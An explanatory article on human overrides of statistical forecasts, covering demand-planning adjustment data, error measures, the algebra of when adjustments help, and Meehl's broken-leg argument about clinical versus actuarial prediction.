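# Judgmental overrides of statistical forecasts and the broken-leg exception

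## What is a judgmental override, and when does it improve a forecast?

A judgmental override is a change that a person makes to a statistical model's output, usually because they believe they know something the model leaves out. For example, a planner might raise a sales forecast before a promotion, or a judge might detain a defendant who gets a low score from a risk formula. Doctors also override diagnostic rules, recruiters override hiring tests, and people who supervise AI systems can often block what a system proposes. The American psychologist Paul Meehl provided the standard defence of overrides with his broken-leg case, in which a rare and clearly established fact missing from the model makes its prediction plainly wrong in a particular instance.

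The largest body of data on whether most overrides rest on facts of that kind comes from demand forecasting, the prediction of how much of each product a company will sell. Companies in this field often record the software's forecast, the figure a person changed it to, and what customers then bought, so anyone with these records can check whether the change helped.

### The planning routine

Forecasting software predicts demand for every stock keeping unit, or SKU, once a month, or once a week at some retailers. An SKU is one product line as counted in inventory, so a shampoo in two bottle sizes is two SKUs. The method is usually simple. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, studied four supply-chain companies whose systems mostly ran variants of exponential smoothing, a weighted average of past sales in which recent periods count for more.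 The software's prediction, before anyone changes it, is called the statistical forecast, or baseline.

A demand planner then reviews the forecasts for important products and can adjust them. At the four companies, the planner brought the baselines to a meeting with colleagues from marketing, production and sales. The group compared the baselines with promotional plans, weather forecasts, stock figures and news from customers, and agreed on a final forecast, which purchasing and production then used.

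Forecasters can't give every SKU this treatment. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a retailer with four forecasters and more than 26,000 forecasts a week, and a pharmaceutical company that spent about 80 person-hours a month on 17 review meetings. Even so, the survey *Forecasting* (2020) calls adjusting model outputs the most frequent form of judgmental forecasting in practice. AI systems have also begun to make these adjustments. *Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the two steps but assigns the adjustment to an agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The agent may revise the baseline only through a restricted set of actions backed by evidence.

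### Adjustments, reversals and vetoes

An adjustment is an override that changes a number, such as raising a forecast from 600 to 650. A reversal changes a yes-or-no prediction, as when a formula predicts that a parole applicant is likely to reoffend and the board predicts that he will not. An adjustment can be in the right direction but too large, whereas a reversal is either right or wrong. If wrongly predicting yes is as bad as wrongly predicting no, a reversal is worth making only when the model is more likely to be wrong than right.

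A veto is the power to block an output or action without having to supply a better one. For example, a manager might stop an automatic purchase order and leave the quantity open. A veto is harder to score than an adjustment because the manager records no alternative number. Judging it requires working out what the blocked order would have led to and comparing that with what the company did instead.

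### New information and new readings of old information

Two planners can both enter 650 for different reasons. Suppose the first has learnt that marketing will run a promotion in March, and the software doesn't account for promotions. She has private information, which is knowledge relevant to the outcome that isn't in the model. *Judgmental Adjustment*, a glossary entry from the forecasting trade institute IBF, gives a product recall as another example, since a recall changes what a competitor will sell and may happen after the software has run.

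The second planner has looked at the same sales history the software used and thinks the last two months look like the start of a rise. He has replaced the formula's weighting of the past with his own, without adding any new facts to the forecast.

Fildes and colleagues found both motives in the companies they studied: intelligence about coming events, and a feeling that the software had got the number wrong. Planners at two of the four companies had some grounds for that feeling, because a forecast that merely repeated the last period's sales did well against the software. But this is a much stronger reason to buy or tune a better model than to correct the model by eye, SKU by SKU. In a conference abstract, Fildes and Goodwin add two more prompts for overrides that bring in no new facts about demand: a large error in the previous forecast and a leaning towards optimism.

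A planner can also have information that is new to the model but worthless. Sales, marketing and finance all send the planner material, and *Use and misuse of information in supply chain forecasting of promotion effects* describes much of it as having no predictive value or an unknown one. A salesman's hunch that a big customer "seems keen" is additional information because it is not in the sales history, but only a record of how such hunches turned out could show that it is relevant.

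### How to score a forecast

A forecast's error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a negative error means the forecast was too high. The absolute error is the error without its sign. If the forecast is 600 and sales are 580, the error is −20 and the absolute error is 20.

Companies sell some products by the dozen and others by the hundred thousand, so errors in units are hard to pool across products. Forecasters usually divide each absolute error by actual sales and average the resulting percentages to get the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE). Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, call MAPE the most popular measure in practice and explain how it misleads. They borrow an example from Kolassa and Schutz in which sales vary evenly between 10 and 50 units. A forecast of 30, the midpoint, has the smallest average absolute error, 10 units. Yet a forecast of 22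 has a lower MAPE, about 38% against 44%. Choosing forecasts by MAPE therefore favors low ones, because a miss of ten units counts as 100% when sales are 10 but only 20% when sales are 50.

A claim that planners' overrides help or harm forecasts means little unless one knows which error measure was used. Upward adjustments tend to do the most damage when sales turn out low, which is also when percentage errors are most inflated. At a European maker of household products, Davydenko and Fildes found that adjustments had raised the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) from 47.9% to 56.9%. But when they divided each product's average absolute error after adjustment by its average absolute error before, then averaged those ratios across products, they found that the same adjustments had cut the error by 10%.

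Bias is the average error with the sign kept. If a planner's forecasts are 40 too high one month and 40 too low the next, the average absolute error is 40 and the bias is zero. Fildes and colleagues call this mean bias. They distinguish it from regression bias, in which forecasts fail to track the ups and downs in sales and may be too high when sales are low and too low when sales are high. Mean bias matters in a warehouse because restocking rules assume that forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average.

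Forecast value added is the gain or loss in accuracy or bias from adjusting a statistical forecast. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) describes it as the common yardstick for adjustments. It rightly compares the adjusted forecast with the unadjusted one, since a planner whose forecasts miss by 5% has made them less accurate if the baselines would have missed by 4%.

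All of these measures assume that the planner was trying to predict sales, which is not always true. Forecasters at the retailer that Fildes and Goodwin studied might raise a baseline of 500 to 550, reasoning that 550 units of stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. They called the result a forecast, although it was a decision about how much stock to hold. In *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting*, Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov (2024) distinguish a demand forecast from a demand plan, which adds requirements such as the service level, roughly the chance that stock will cover demand. Makers of everyday consumer goods set that target far above 50%, so a planner who has it in mind tends to enter a number above the middle of the range of likely sales. Fahimnia and colleagues report earlier experiments in which forecasters did this even when they were told to give the most likely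 value and were paid for accuracy. If a data set mixes forecasts and plans, some of the numbers that look like bad judgment will be sensible plans.

### One adjustment

In this example, a planner raises a baseline forecast of 600 units to 650. Fildes and Goodwin use these figures with sales of 580, but the other two rows of the table are invented. The last column gives forecast value added in units of absolute error.

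| Actual sales | Absolute error at 600 | Absolute error at 650 | Forecast value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 580 | 20 | 70 | −50 |
| 620 | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| 700 | 100 | 50 | +50 |

Suppose a planner raises a statistical forecast from 600 to 650. If sales turn out to be 580, the adjustment is wrong-sided, meaning that it moves the forecast away from the outcome. A wrong-sided adjustment can't help, whatever its size. If sales are 620, the planner has the direction right, but the forecast still gets worse because the increase of 50 overshoots a gap of 20. If sales are 700, the adjustment improves the forecast, even though it covers only half of the gap.

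A short derivation gives the general rule. Write e for the baseline's error and a for the adjustment. The adjusted forecast is the baseline plus a, so its error is e − a. The adjustment helps if

|e − a| < |e|.

Squaring both sides and cancelling e² leaves a² < 2ea. If a and e have opposite signs, the right-hand side is negative and the condition fails. If they have the same sign, dividing by the size of a gives |a| < 2|e|. An adjustment therefore lowers the absolute error only if it has the same sign as the baseline's error and is less than twice its size. With sales of 620, any final forecast between 600 and 640 beats the baseline, but 650 does not.

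The second half of the rule limits an adjustment to twice the baseline's error, which nobody knows in advance. When the baseline is nearly right, even a small adjustment can be too large. If the baseline is going to miss by 3 units, a planner who adds 10 makes the forecast worse. Automated adjusters face the same difficulty. *JudgeCast* (2026) presents a system that revises its own base forecasts, and its analysis of failures on data from PJM, an American electricity grid operator, includes adjustments in the wrong direction and adjustments to forecasts that were already close. When the forecast was already close, similar past situations generally supported the change, and nothing available at the time indicated that the baseline's error would be unusually small. A well-reasoned adjustment can still turn out badly, which is one reason to judge adjustments in bulk.

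### Many adjustments

Suppose the three rows of the table are three successive months, with a baseline of 600 and an entry of 650 each time. The average absolute error rises from 46.7 to 50, so the planner seems to have made the forecast slightly worse. But the bias shrinks from 33 units too low to 17 units too high, and the average squared error falls from 3,600 to about 2,767. The squared error falls because squaring gives one miss of 100 the same weight as twenty-five misses of 20, so the month in which the planner halved a large error outweighs the two in which he enlarged small ones. The best measure for a company depends on whether a few big misses cost it more than many small ones.

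Squared error also has tidy algebra, and the algebra separates what planners know from how they use it. Let E[ ] stand for an average over many forecasts. The mean squared error before adjustment is E[e²]. Afterwards it is

E[(e − a)²] = E[e²] − 2E[ea] + E[a²].

Adjusting therefore lowers the mean squared error by 2E[ea] − E[a²]. The first term is the credit for adjustments that move with the baseline's errors, up when the baseline is too low and down when it is too high. The second is a charge for adjusting at all, and it grows with the square of the adjustment. The credit exceeds the charge only if

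b = E[ea] / E[a²] > 1/2.

The ratio b is the slope of the line through zero that best predicts the baseline's error from the adjustment. It is the fraction of a typical adjustment that turns out to be warranted. If planners add 100 units and sales are on average 80 above the baseline, b is 0.8, and their adjustments help. In the three months above, b is two thirds.

A b of exactly 1 means that the adjustments are the right size on average. The remaining error has no linear relation to the adjustment, so rescaling the adjustments would not improve the forecast. This is close to what Fildes and colleagues call efficiency, the best possible use of relevant new information. If b is above 1, the planners' adjustments are too small. If b is between 1/2 and 1, the adjustments improve the forecast, but less than rescaled adjustments would. If b is between 0 and 1/2, the adjustments contain information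 about the outcome but still make the forecast worse.

That last range is the important one. Suppose a certain kind of promotion lifts sales by 30 units on average, with some random scatter, and the planner always adds 100. Then b is 0.3. Leaving the baseline alone adds 30² = 900 to the expected squared error from the scatter. Adding 100 overshoots by 70 on average, which adds 70² = 4,900 instead. The planner knew about a promotion that the software did not allow for, but her adjustment still increased the expected squared error by 4,000, or 0.4E[a²], where E[a²] is 100² = 10,000. If she had added 30, she would have removed the whole 900, or 0.09E[a²].

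The same holds for any set of adjustments with a b of 0.3. Multiplying every adjustment by a factor k reduces the mean squared error by (2kb − k²)E[a²]. With b at 0.3, full-size adjustments (k = 1) therefore increase the error by 0.4E[a²], while adjustments scaled by k = 0.3 reduce it by 0.09E[a²]. The best factor is always b, and any factor between zero and 2b beats the unadjusted baseline, so a company doesn't need to know b precisely. If the true value is 0.3, halving the adjustments still reduces the error by 0.05E[a²].

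### Knowing something and using it well

Weak information on the planner's part can lower b, and so can adjustments that are too large for the information behind them. Let r be the correlation between adjustments and baseline errors, both measured from zero. Scaled optimally, the adjustments would remove a share r² of the baseline's mean squared error, so r² measures how much the planners know. If the planners made every adjustment ten times as large, b would fall to a tenth of its value and the forecasts would be very poor, but r would stay the same because the planners' information would not have changed.

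Some evidence suggests that r² can be substantial. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) summarises a 1990 study by Blattberg and Hoch that compared managers' forecasts with statistical models at five companies. The managers' forecasts explained on average 25% of the variance that the models left unexplained, and combining the two improved accuracy. If a planner's adjustments were equally informative, so that r is one half, adjustments of the right size could remove a quarter of the squared error. They would increase it, however, if their typical size (the root mean square) exceeded that of the baseline's error. This comparison is rough because Blattberg and Hoch combined two separate forecasts, whereas a planner sees the baseline before changing it.

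Their remedy was to average the model's and the manager's forecasts with equal weight. Fildes and colleagues point out that if the manager has already adjusted the model's forecast, this average halves the adjustment. By the formula above, halving beats both the baseline and the full adjustment whenever b is between 1/4 and 3/4, a wide enough range to make it a sensible first guess. Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero Arenas (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, found that a straight line fitted to one distributor's data came very close to halving, which puts b near one half. They then fitted curves that predict the final forecast's error from the size of the adjustment, and used them to correct held-out forecasts. This reduced MAPE on those forecasts from 25.6% to about 22%. The planners had useful information but gave it too much weight, and a formula could recover part of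 it without knowing the reasons for their adjustments.

A single shrinking factor, however, treats all adjustments alike, even when some should get more weight than others. At the three manufacturers, the weights that Fildes and colleagues fitted, which approximate b, were 0.45 for upward adjustments and 0.99 for downward ones. Halving both kinds of adjustment would improve the upward ones and make the downward ones worse. The same problem can arise among adjustments in the same direction. Suppose most of a planner's adjustments are false exceptions, cases that he treats as exceptional although the model's prediction was the better one, and his b comes out at 0.3. One day a customer cancels a standing order for 400 of the 600 units in the baseline. The planner enters 200, but the company's correction shrinks his change to 30%, and the forecast goes out as 480 instead of 200.

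## What is Meehl's broken-leg exception?

The cancelled order is a warehouse version of a case that Paul Meehl set out in the 1950s, when psychologists were arguing over whether a formula could predict people's behavior better than a trained clinician. Meehl practised psychotherapy himself, and in a 1956 paper he credited clinicians with powers that are almost impossible to duplicate, because a clinician is "an organism like his client". But he did not think those powers would show in straight prediction.

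In this literature, clinical prediction means combining information in one's head, often after discussing it with colleagues. Actuarial prediction means combining it by a fixed rule derived from records of earlier cases. The terms refer only to how the information is combined. A formula can use a psychiatrist's impression of a patient as an input, so a clinician who predicts less accurately than the formula may still supply some of its data.

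Meehl used the broken-leg example in two works. His book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compares the two methods, and his short paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* (1957) addresses what to do when they disagree about a particular person.

### The professor and the equation

In the 1957 version, a sociologist has an equation that predicts whether people will go to the movies on a given night. It gives a .90 probability that Professor X will go tonight. Then Professor X's doctor reports that the professor has just broken his leg. The sociologist sensibly drops the .90 and predicts that Professor X will stay at home.

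The equation takes no account of broken legs because nobody in the sociologist's data had one. He fitted it to 500 cases and then cross-validated it by testing it on 250 new ones. If one person in a thousand has a leg in plaster on any given night, a sample of 750 has nearly an even chance of containing no such person. Even one or two would be too few to estimate a weight for broken legs.

The sociologist bases his prediction on the large body of everyday experience showing that injuries of this kind stop people from getting about, which they must do to go to the movies. He has no figures on broken legs and moviegoing specifically. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, retell the story with the professor immobilized in a hip cast, which addresses the objection that someone with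 a broken leg could go to the movies on crutches.

One could try to repair the procedure by adding broken legs to it as a "stop" item, Meehl's term for a listed fact that means the user should set the formula aside. Stop items work well for foreseen exceptions, but Grove and Meehl point out that many different facts, each rare, can together apply to a sizable share of cases. Suppose there are 200 such facts, each occurring independently in one case in 2,000. Nearly a tenth of all cases will then have at least one. Nobody could list all such facts in advance, which is the best argument for letting a person recognize an exception that isn't on the list.

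### Veteran Jones and his mother

Meehl named four features that make the broken leg a safe reason to abandon the equation. It is an objective fact that an X-ray can confirm. Its correlation with immobility is nearly perfect. It has no interaction effects, meaning that other factors, such as the professor's age, politics or love of films, do not change its effect. The prediction relies on common sense and a little mechanics rather than on a doubtful theory.

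Meehl contrasted the professor with a veteran called Jones. A formula with a 75% hit rate makes a prediction about Jones, but his clinician wants to predict the opposite because he thinks Jones has a problem with his mother. Unlike a broken leg, this problem can't be confirmed by an X-ray, and a second clinician reading the same file might not find one. Nobody has measured how often such a problem makes the formula's prediction fail, and other things in Jones's life could cancel its effect or reverse it. The clinician also needs a theory of how a man's feelings about his mother affect his adult behavior, and psychologists dispute those theories.

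Moderate doubts of this sort are enough to sink an override. Suppose the clinician is right about the mother problem 70% of the time, and a real mother problem makes the formula fail 60% of the time. If there is no such problem, the formula fails at its usual rate of 25%. The chance that it fails for Jones is then

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.495.

Even with these invented figures, which are favorable to the clinician, reversing the prediction would be slightly worse than leaving it alone. In the broken-leg case, the first two numbers are both close to 1.

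Grove and Meehl argue that parole boards, psychotherapists and admissions committees usually don't know the special fact or its link to the outcome with much accuracy, and that people who cite the broken leg to dismiss the research are deceiving themselves.

### Is Jones one of the formula's failures?

The clinician has a better argument than the mother problem. The formula is wrong for 25% of patients, and he can say that Jones is one of them. The 75% hit rate describes the whole group, so it can't rule this out.

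The psychologist Gordon Allport had gone further in 1942, in a passage reprinted in Recht's *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025). Allport wrote that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. He thought the delinquent was either certain to reoffend or certain not to, and that someone who knew all the causes could say which. That may be so, but no clinician knows all the causes. The argument about Jones is more modest and harder to rebut, because it requires only that the clinician know enough to identify some of the formula's mistakes.

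Meehl conceded that a clinician can coherently call a patient an exception to the formula, provided he doesn't do so too often. If he declares half of his patients to be exceptions, and the formula is wrong about a quarter of all his patients, then at least half of his declarations are wrong, and at best he makes as many errors as the formula.

Whether he is right about Jones is harder to establish. One can look up earlier patients who resembled Jones, but every added detail makes that group smaller. Ten yes-or-no facts divide patients into 1,024 categories, as Grove and Meehl note, so a sample of 500 averages less than one patient per category. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest group that is still large enough to give a stable frequency. Grove and Meehl find this unsatisfactory because stability is a matter of degree and his advice includes no cutoff.

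Once the group has shrunk to Jones alone, there is no frequency to consult, so the clinician has to rely on inductive probability, the degree to which all the evidence supports a conclusion. This is legitimate, since the sociologist also relied on it when he dropped his equation. But nobody can calculate it for a case like Jones's, so if one clinician puts the chance that Jones is an exception at 90% and another at 40%, they have no agreed way to settle their disagreement.

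Meehl's remedy was to track the clinician's accuracy. Each time the clinician says that a patient is different, someone records the claim and how sure he was, and later records whether he was right. Jones may be unique, but the cases in which the clinician felt sure form a group, so their hit rate can be measured. In the last paragraph of his 1954 book, which Recht quotes, Meehl concludes that if the clinician's hit rate in these cases is below the formula's, it would be wise to ignore him, and "always the actuary will have the final word".

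Such a record takes time to build. A clinician who sees 200 patients a year and overrides the formula for 5% of them makes ten overrides a year. Getting seven of those ten right would be weak evidence of skill, because someone tossing a coin would do at least that well about 17% of the time. A clinic could get an answer sooner by pooling its clinicians' overrides, but the pooled record would describe the average clinician and might hide one who is unusually good.

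Meehl concluded in 1957 that a clinician should overrule a formula when the psychological facts are as clear as a broken leg, but otherwise very seldom.

### The record of clinicians against formulas

He could be that strict because the evidence so strongly favored formulas. In his 1954 book he found 16 to 20 relevant studies, depending on how strictly one chose them. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better, according to a passage quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl later withdrew that exception because Hovey and Stauffacher had used inflated test statistics in the study, and Meehl should have scored it as a tie. By 1957 he had 27 studies, of which 17 favored the formula, 10 were ties and none favored the clinician.

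In a typical comparison of judgment with statistics, Theodore Sarbin examined two sets of predictions of the first-term grades of 162 freshmen at the University of Minnesota. A clerk put each student's high school rank and aptitude test score into an equation. Counsellors, most of them with doctorates, had those two numbers plus other test scores, an eight-page form completed by the student, an interviewer's notes and an interview of their own. For women, the counsellors' predictions correlated .69 with actual grades and the clerk's .70. For men, the figures were .35 and .45. In his book, Meehl treats the two methods as not significantly different, but Grove and Meehl later call the gap for men significant. With only 73 men in the sample, the earlier reading seems safer. On either reading, the extra information gave the counsellors no advantage over the equation.

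In other studies the gap was large. In 1941 Wittman published a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Of the patients who went into remission, the scale had correctly predicted 90% and the hospital's psychiatrists 52%. Among patients who did not improve, the figures were 85% and 49%. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, such as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character, and Wittman chose the weights by judgment. Even so, the psychiatrists predicted far less accurately than the scale when they combined the evidence in their heads.

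Meehl was cautious about the early studies and thought Sarbin had declared a general victory for statistics too soon. He complained that the studies included little information about the clinicians' skill, and that only five scored each clinician separately. Some of the formulas had an unfair advantage because researchers had tested them on the same people used to fit them. Nearly all the studies also dealt with one of three outcomes: success in training, reoffending, or recovery from psychosis.

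Later work removed much of that doubt. Grove and Meehl give the main results of a meta-analysis that Grove and four colleagues published in 2000. It covers 136 studies with 617 comparisons, on subjects ranging from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The researchers calculated the median difference between the two methods in each study and declared a winner only when it was fairly large, equivalent to a hit rate of 60% against 50%. By this standard, 64 studies favored the formula, 64 were ties and 8 favored the clinicians. Those eight had no obvious feature in common that would point to a field in which clinicians do better. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2006. Recht reports that 52% of their 48 comparisons favored the formula, 38% were about equal and 10% favored the clinician.

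Clinicians in these studies had ample opportunity to find broken legs. In most of the 136, they had all of the formula's information and more, and the formula never had more than they did. Grove and Meehl divide the cases into those where clinician and formula agree and those where they disagree. Their hit rates are identical where they agree, so clinicians would have the higher overall hit rate if they were right in more than half of the disagreements. Clinicians hardly ever have the higher rate, so when they disagree with the formula, they must usually be wrong about as often as they are right, or more often.

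Grove and Meehl admit a page later that this doesn't show clinicians are wrong when they spot something special. Many disagreements, perhaps most, involve no special fact. The clinician has weighed the same information differently, or has weighed it inconsistently from one day to another. A small number of good exceptions could be lost among these disagreements.

Suppose a formula is right in 750 of 1,000 cases and a clinician disagrees with it in 200. In 20 of the disagreements he has noticed a special fact, and he is right in 16. In the other 180 he has only weighed the evidence differently, and he is right in 70. He is right in 86 of the 200 disagreements and the formula in 114, so his total is 722. He would be right in 762 cases if he overrode the formula only in the 20 special cases, and in 710 if he overrode it only in the other 180.

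Grove and Meehl therefore thought that clinicians should learn to generally defer to the formula and set a high threshold for departing from it. They called the question very important but knew of no study that had addressed it. Researchers have since run experiments in which judges see the formula's answer, and have devised tests for private information.

### How good an exception-spotter has to be

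"A high threshold" can be made exact for yes-or-no predictions. Let r now stand for the probability that the model is right. A person flags some of its predictions as exceptions and reverses every one she flags. Let h be the share of the model's errors that she flags and f the share of its correct predictions that she flags. A reversal turns an error into a correct prediction and a correct prediction into an error, so her accuracy is

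r(1 − f) + (1 − r)h.

Without her it would be r. The difference is (1 − r)h − rf, which is positive only if

h / f > r / (1 − r).

She has to flag the model's errors more than r/(1 − r) times as often as she flags its correct predictions. That ratio is 3 for the formula used on Jones, which is right 75% of the time, 9 for a model that is right 90% of the time, and 99 for one that is right 99% of the time.

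The table shows three invented cases, each with 1,000 predictions.

| Model's accuracy | Errors she flags | Correct predictions she flags | Accuracy after reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 86% |
| 90% | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 93.2% |
| 99% | 5 of 10 | about 20 of 990 | 97.5% |

In the top row, she catches half of the model's errors and wrongly flags only 10% of its correct predictions. This shows real skill, since she is five times as likely to flag an error as a correct prediction. But correct predictions outnumber errors nine to one, so she fixes 50 errors and spoils 90 correct predictions. In the middle row, she wrongly flags only 2% of the correct predictions and comfortably beats the model.

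In the bottom row, she still flags half the errors and 2% of the correct predictions, but the model has improved and her overrides now make it worse. Her ratio of 25 is well above the 9 she needs with a model that is right 90% of the time, but far below the 99 she needs with one that is right 99% of the time. She breaks even at about 96%. An organization that replaces its model with one more accurate than that should expect her overrides to start doing harm, even though her judgment hasn't declined. The reverse can also happen, since Recht warns that statistical rules lose accuracy as the population changes. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 75%, the ratio she needs falls from 9 to 3.

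The condition also explains why clinicians find the case for overrides more convincing than they should, given the data. Grove and Meehl remark that clinicians concentrate on the occasions when they could have prevented one of the formula's mistakes, which make up h. Clinicians don't hold case conferences about patients for whom the formula was right and they were tempted to overrule it, so f goes unnoticed, although it matters more when r is high.

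Meehl's four features can all be read as ways of keeping f near zero. A false flag arises when the special fact isn't really there, or when it is there and the outcome follows the formula anyway. An X-ray rules out the first possibility. A near-perfect correlation with no interactions and no doubtful theory rules out, or nearly rules out, the second. A sociologist who reverses the equation's prediction only for broken legs will miss almost all of its errors, since most people who stay at home don't have a broken leg. His h is therefore tiny, but that is acceptable if f is even smaller.

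The condition assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If they are not, the required ratio is r/(1 − r) multiplied by the harm of a wrong reversal and divided by the harm of an uncorrected error. Suppose a model clears patients of a dangerous infection and is right 99% of the time, and missing an infection is twenty times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test. A doctor who orders extra tests then needs a ratio of about 5 rather than 99, so her overrides could be worth making even if they lower the hit rate.

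### Recht's objection to scoring by averages

Recht accepts the record of statistical prediction against expert judgment but denies that it is much of a discovery. In his view, Meehl's rules decided the contest in advance, because both sides had to predict from recorded data and were judged by their average score.

His argument starts by grouping people who have the same recorded data. Let q be the share of a group for whom the outcome occurs. Under the rules, everyone in the group must receive the same prediction p. Suppose the score is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The group's average score is then

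q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2qp + q,

and lower is better. The expression is smallest when p equals q. So the best possible prediction is the group's own rate, and if the future resembles the past, a table of past rates will come close to it. Other ways of scoring lead to different predictions, but these still depend only on q. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of measure fixes the best procedure.

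The algebra is correct, but it excludes the broken leg by assuming that people with the same recorded data must get the same prediction. Professor X and a colleague with the same data would both get .90, even if one of them is in a hip cast. Scoring by averages doesn't require identical predictions. Suppose 1,000 people have the professor's data and 900 of them go to the movies. Predicting .90 for everyone gives an average squared error of .090. Now suppose five of the 100 who stay at home have broken legs, and a doctor who knows this changes the prediction for those five to zero. The average error falls to about .086. If the predictions are yes or no, the hit rate rises from 90% to 90.5%. Someone who can really spot exceptions gets a better average score, so we can test for that ability by comparing average scores.

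Recht says that any information the clinician has must also go into the formula, and that would include the broken leg. But using that information requires a rate for professors with broken legs, and the sociologist's 750 cases include none. A judge can calculate the rate q in the derivation after all the outcomes are known, but beforehand somebody has to estimate it. When a fact has no precedent in the data, common sense can easily do better than a table.

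The studies are also a problem for the claim that statistics wins "almost by definition". That claim assumes that the clinician and the formula have the same data, but in most of the 136 studies the clinicians had information that the formula lacked. It was therefore mathematically possible for them to beat the formula, and the fact that they seldom did is an empirical finding about clinicians.

The objection is still partly right, because a clinician who is skilled at spotting exceptions raises average accuracy only slightly if the exceptions are rare. The doctor in the example adds half a percentage point. A study of 100 people would more likely than not contain no broken leg, and a gain of that size would count as a tie in the meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues. Its 64 ties could include some clinicians whose exceptions helped slightly and others whose exceptions did slight harm. The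 evidence rules out large gains from clinical judgment in most of the settings researchers have studied, but not small ones.

Recht also objects that the people a decision affects care more about what happens to them than about what happens on average. Grove and Meehl answer this kind of objection with a thought experiment. A mad dictator makes a prisoner play Russian roulette once and lets him choose between two six-chamber revolvers, one with a single live round and the other with five. The prisoner would be foolish not to choose the first, even though he will never play again. If a formula is right more often for people like him, he has the same reason to want it used in his case, unless someone knows something about him that the formula doesn't include.

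The reply doesn't address Recht's remaining point, that doctors and judges often weigh benefits the score leaves out. A judge might release a defendant because he has a child to look after, even if she accepts the formula's estimate that he is a high risk. Her decision is like that of the forecasters who entered 550 units to be sure of having enough stock, and comparing hit rates can't show whether either decision was a mistake.

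## Do demand planners' adjustments improve their forecasts?

Meehl wanted someone to write down every claim that a patient was an exception and check later whether it was right. Companies that forecast demand keep a similar record of their planners' adjustments, often thousands a year. In these records, adjustments make forecasts modestly more accurate on average at some companies and less accurate at others. Planners do much better when they lower a forecast than when they raise it.

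### Four companies and 60,000 forecasts

The best-known records come from four companies based in Britain: a pharmaceutical company, a food company, a maker of own-label cleaning products and a national retailer. In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) compared more than 60,000 of the companies' forecasts with what customers then bought.

In an account of the project for practitioners, Fildes and Goodwin report that planners adjusted 75% of the forecasts on average. This is close to the rates at the three manufacturers, which ranged from 61% to 92%, but the retailer's forecasters adjusted only about a tenth of theirs. Because the retailer supplied most of the data, the share of forecasts adjusted across all four companies was 19%.

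Outside the retailer, adjusting lowered the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) by 3.6 percentage points. This average combines a large gain with a large loss. In the 2006 version of the study, Fildes and colleagues grouped the forecasts by what the planner did. The table gives each group's MAPE, excluding the most extreme 2% of values. It also includes a simple forecast that repeats the last period's sales, which forecasters use as a minimum standard.

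| Planner's action | Forecasts | Repeating last sales | Baseline | Final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 39.8% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 41.4% | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Manufacturers, left alone | 3,174 | 37.5% | 60.5% | 60.5% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 27.6% | 32.1% | 64.9% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 24.5% | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| Retailer, left alone | 50,427 | 17.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |

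Planners at the manufacturers reduced a forecast's error by about 20 points when they lowered the forecast, but increased it by about 10 when they raised the forecast. They lowered forecasts less often than they raised them, but the improvements were large enough that adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 points overall.

Fildes and Goodwin estimate that if the manufacturers had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, adjusting would have improved MAPE by over 20 points instead of 3.6. This appears to overstate the effect of a ban. The 3.6 points are the average improvement over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts in the table, but the 20 points are the average over only the 3,392 lowered forecasts. Under a ban, the 4,013 raised forecasts would have stayed at their baselines, with no change in accuracy. The average improvement over all 7,405 would then have been about 9 points,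 still two and a half times the actual improvement.

The manufacturers' planners also missed exceptions. The forecasts they left alone had a MAPE of 60.5% but a median error of only 13.6%, so most of these baselines were good and a few were very inaccurate. Repeating last month's sales would have brought the MAPE down to 37.5%, so in some of the worst cases planners could have seen from the latest sales figure that the baseline was wrong.

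### Raising and lowering

For the three manufacturers, Fildes and colleagues measured how often adjustments were too small, too large or in the wrong direction, and how much each kind changed the percentage error on average. A minus sign means the forecast improved.

| | Too small | Too large | Wrong-sided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upward adjustments, share | 34% | 32% | 34% |
| Change in error, points | −16 | +8 | +44 |
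| Downward adjustments, share | 47% | 25% | 28% |
| Change in error, points | −47 | −15 | +11 |

Planners misjudged the direction only slightly more often when they raised forecasts than when they lowered them. But raising a forecast that should have been lowered added 44 points to the error on average, while lowering one that should have been raised added 11. Even when planners lowered a forecast too far, the adjustment reduced the error on average.

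Part of the difference comes from the size of the adjustments. The average upward adjustment added 57.5% to the baseline, while the average downward adjustment removed 21.7%. Upward adjustments can be larger because a forecast can't fall below zero but has no upper limit.

Another part comes from the error measure. If a planner correctly cuts a baseline forecast of 100 units to 50, the cut removes an error equal to 100% of sales, whereas correctly raising it to 150 removes an error of the same 50 units but only 33% of sales. The cut therefore counts three times as much under MAPE. MAPE also exaggerates the harm from mistaken increases.

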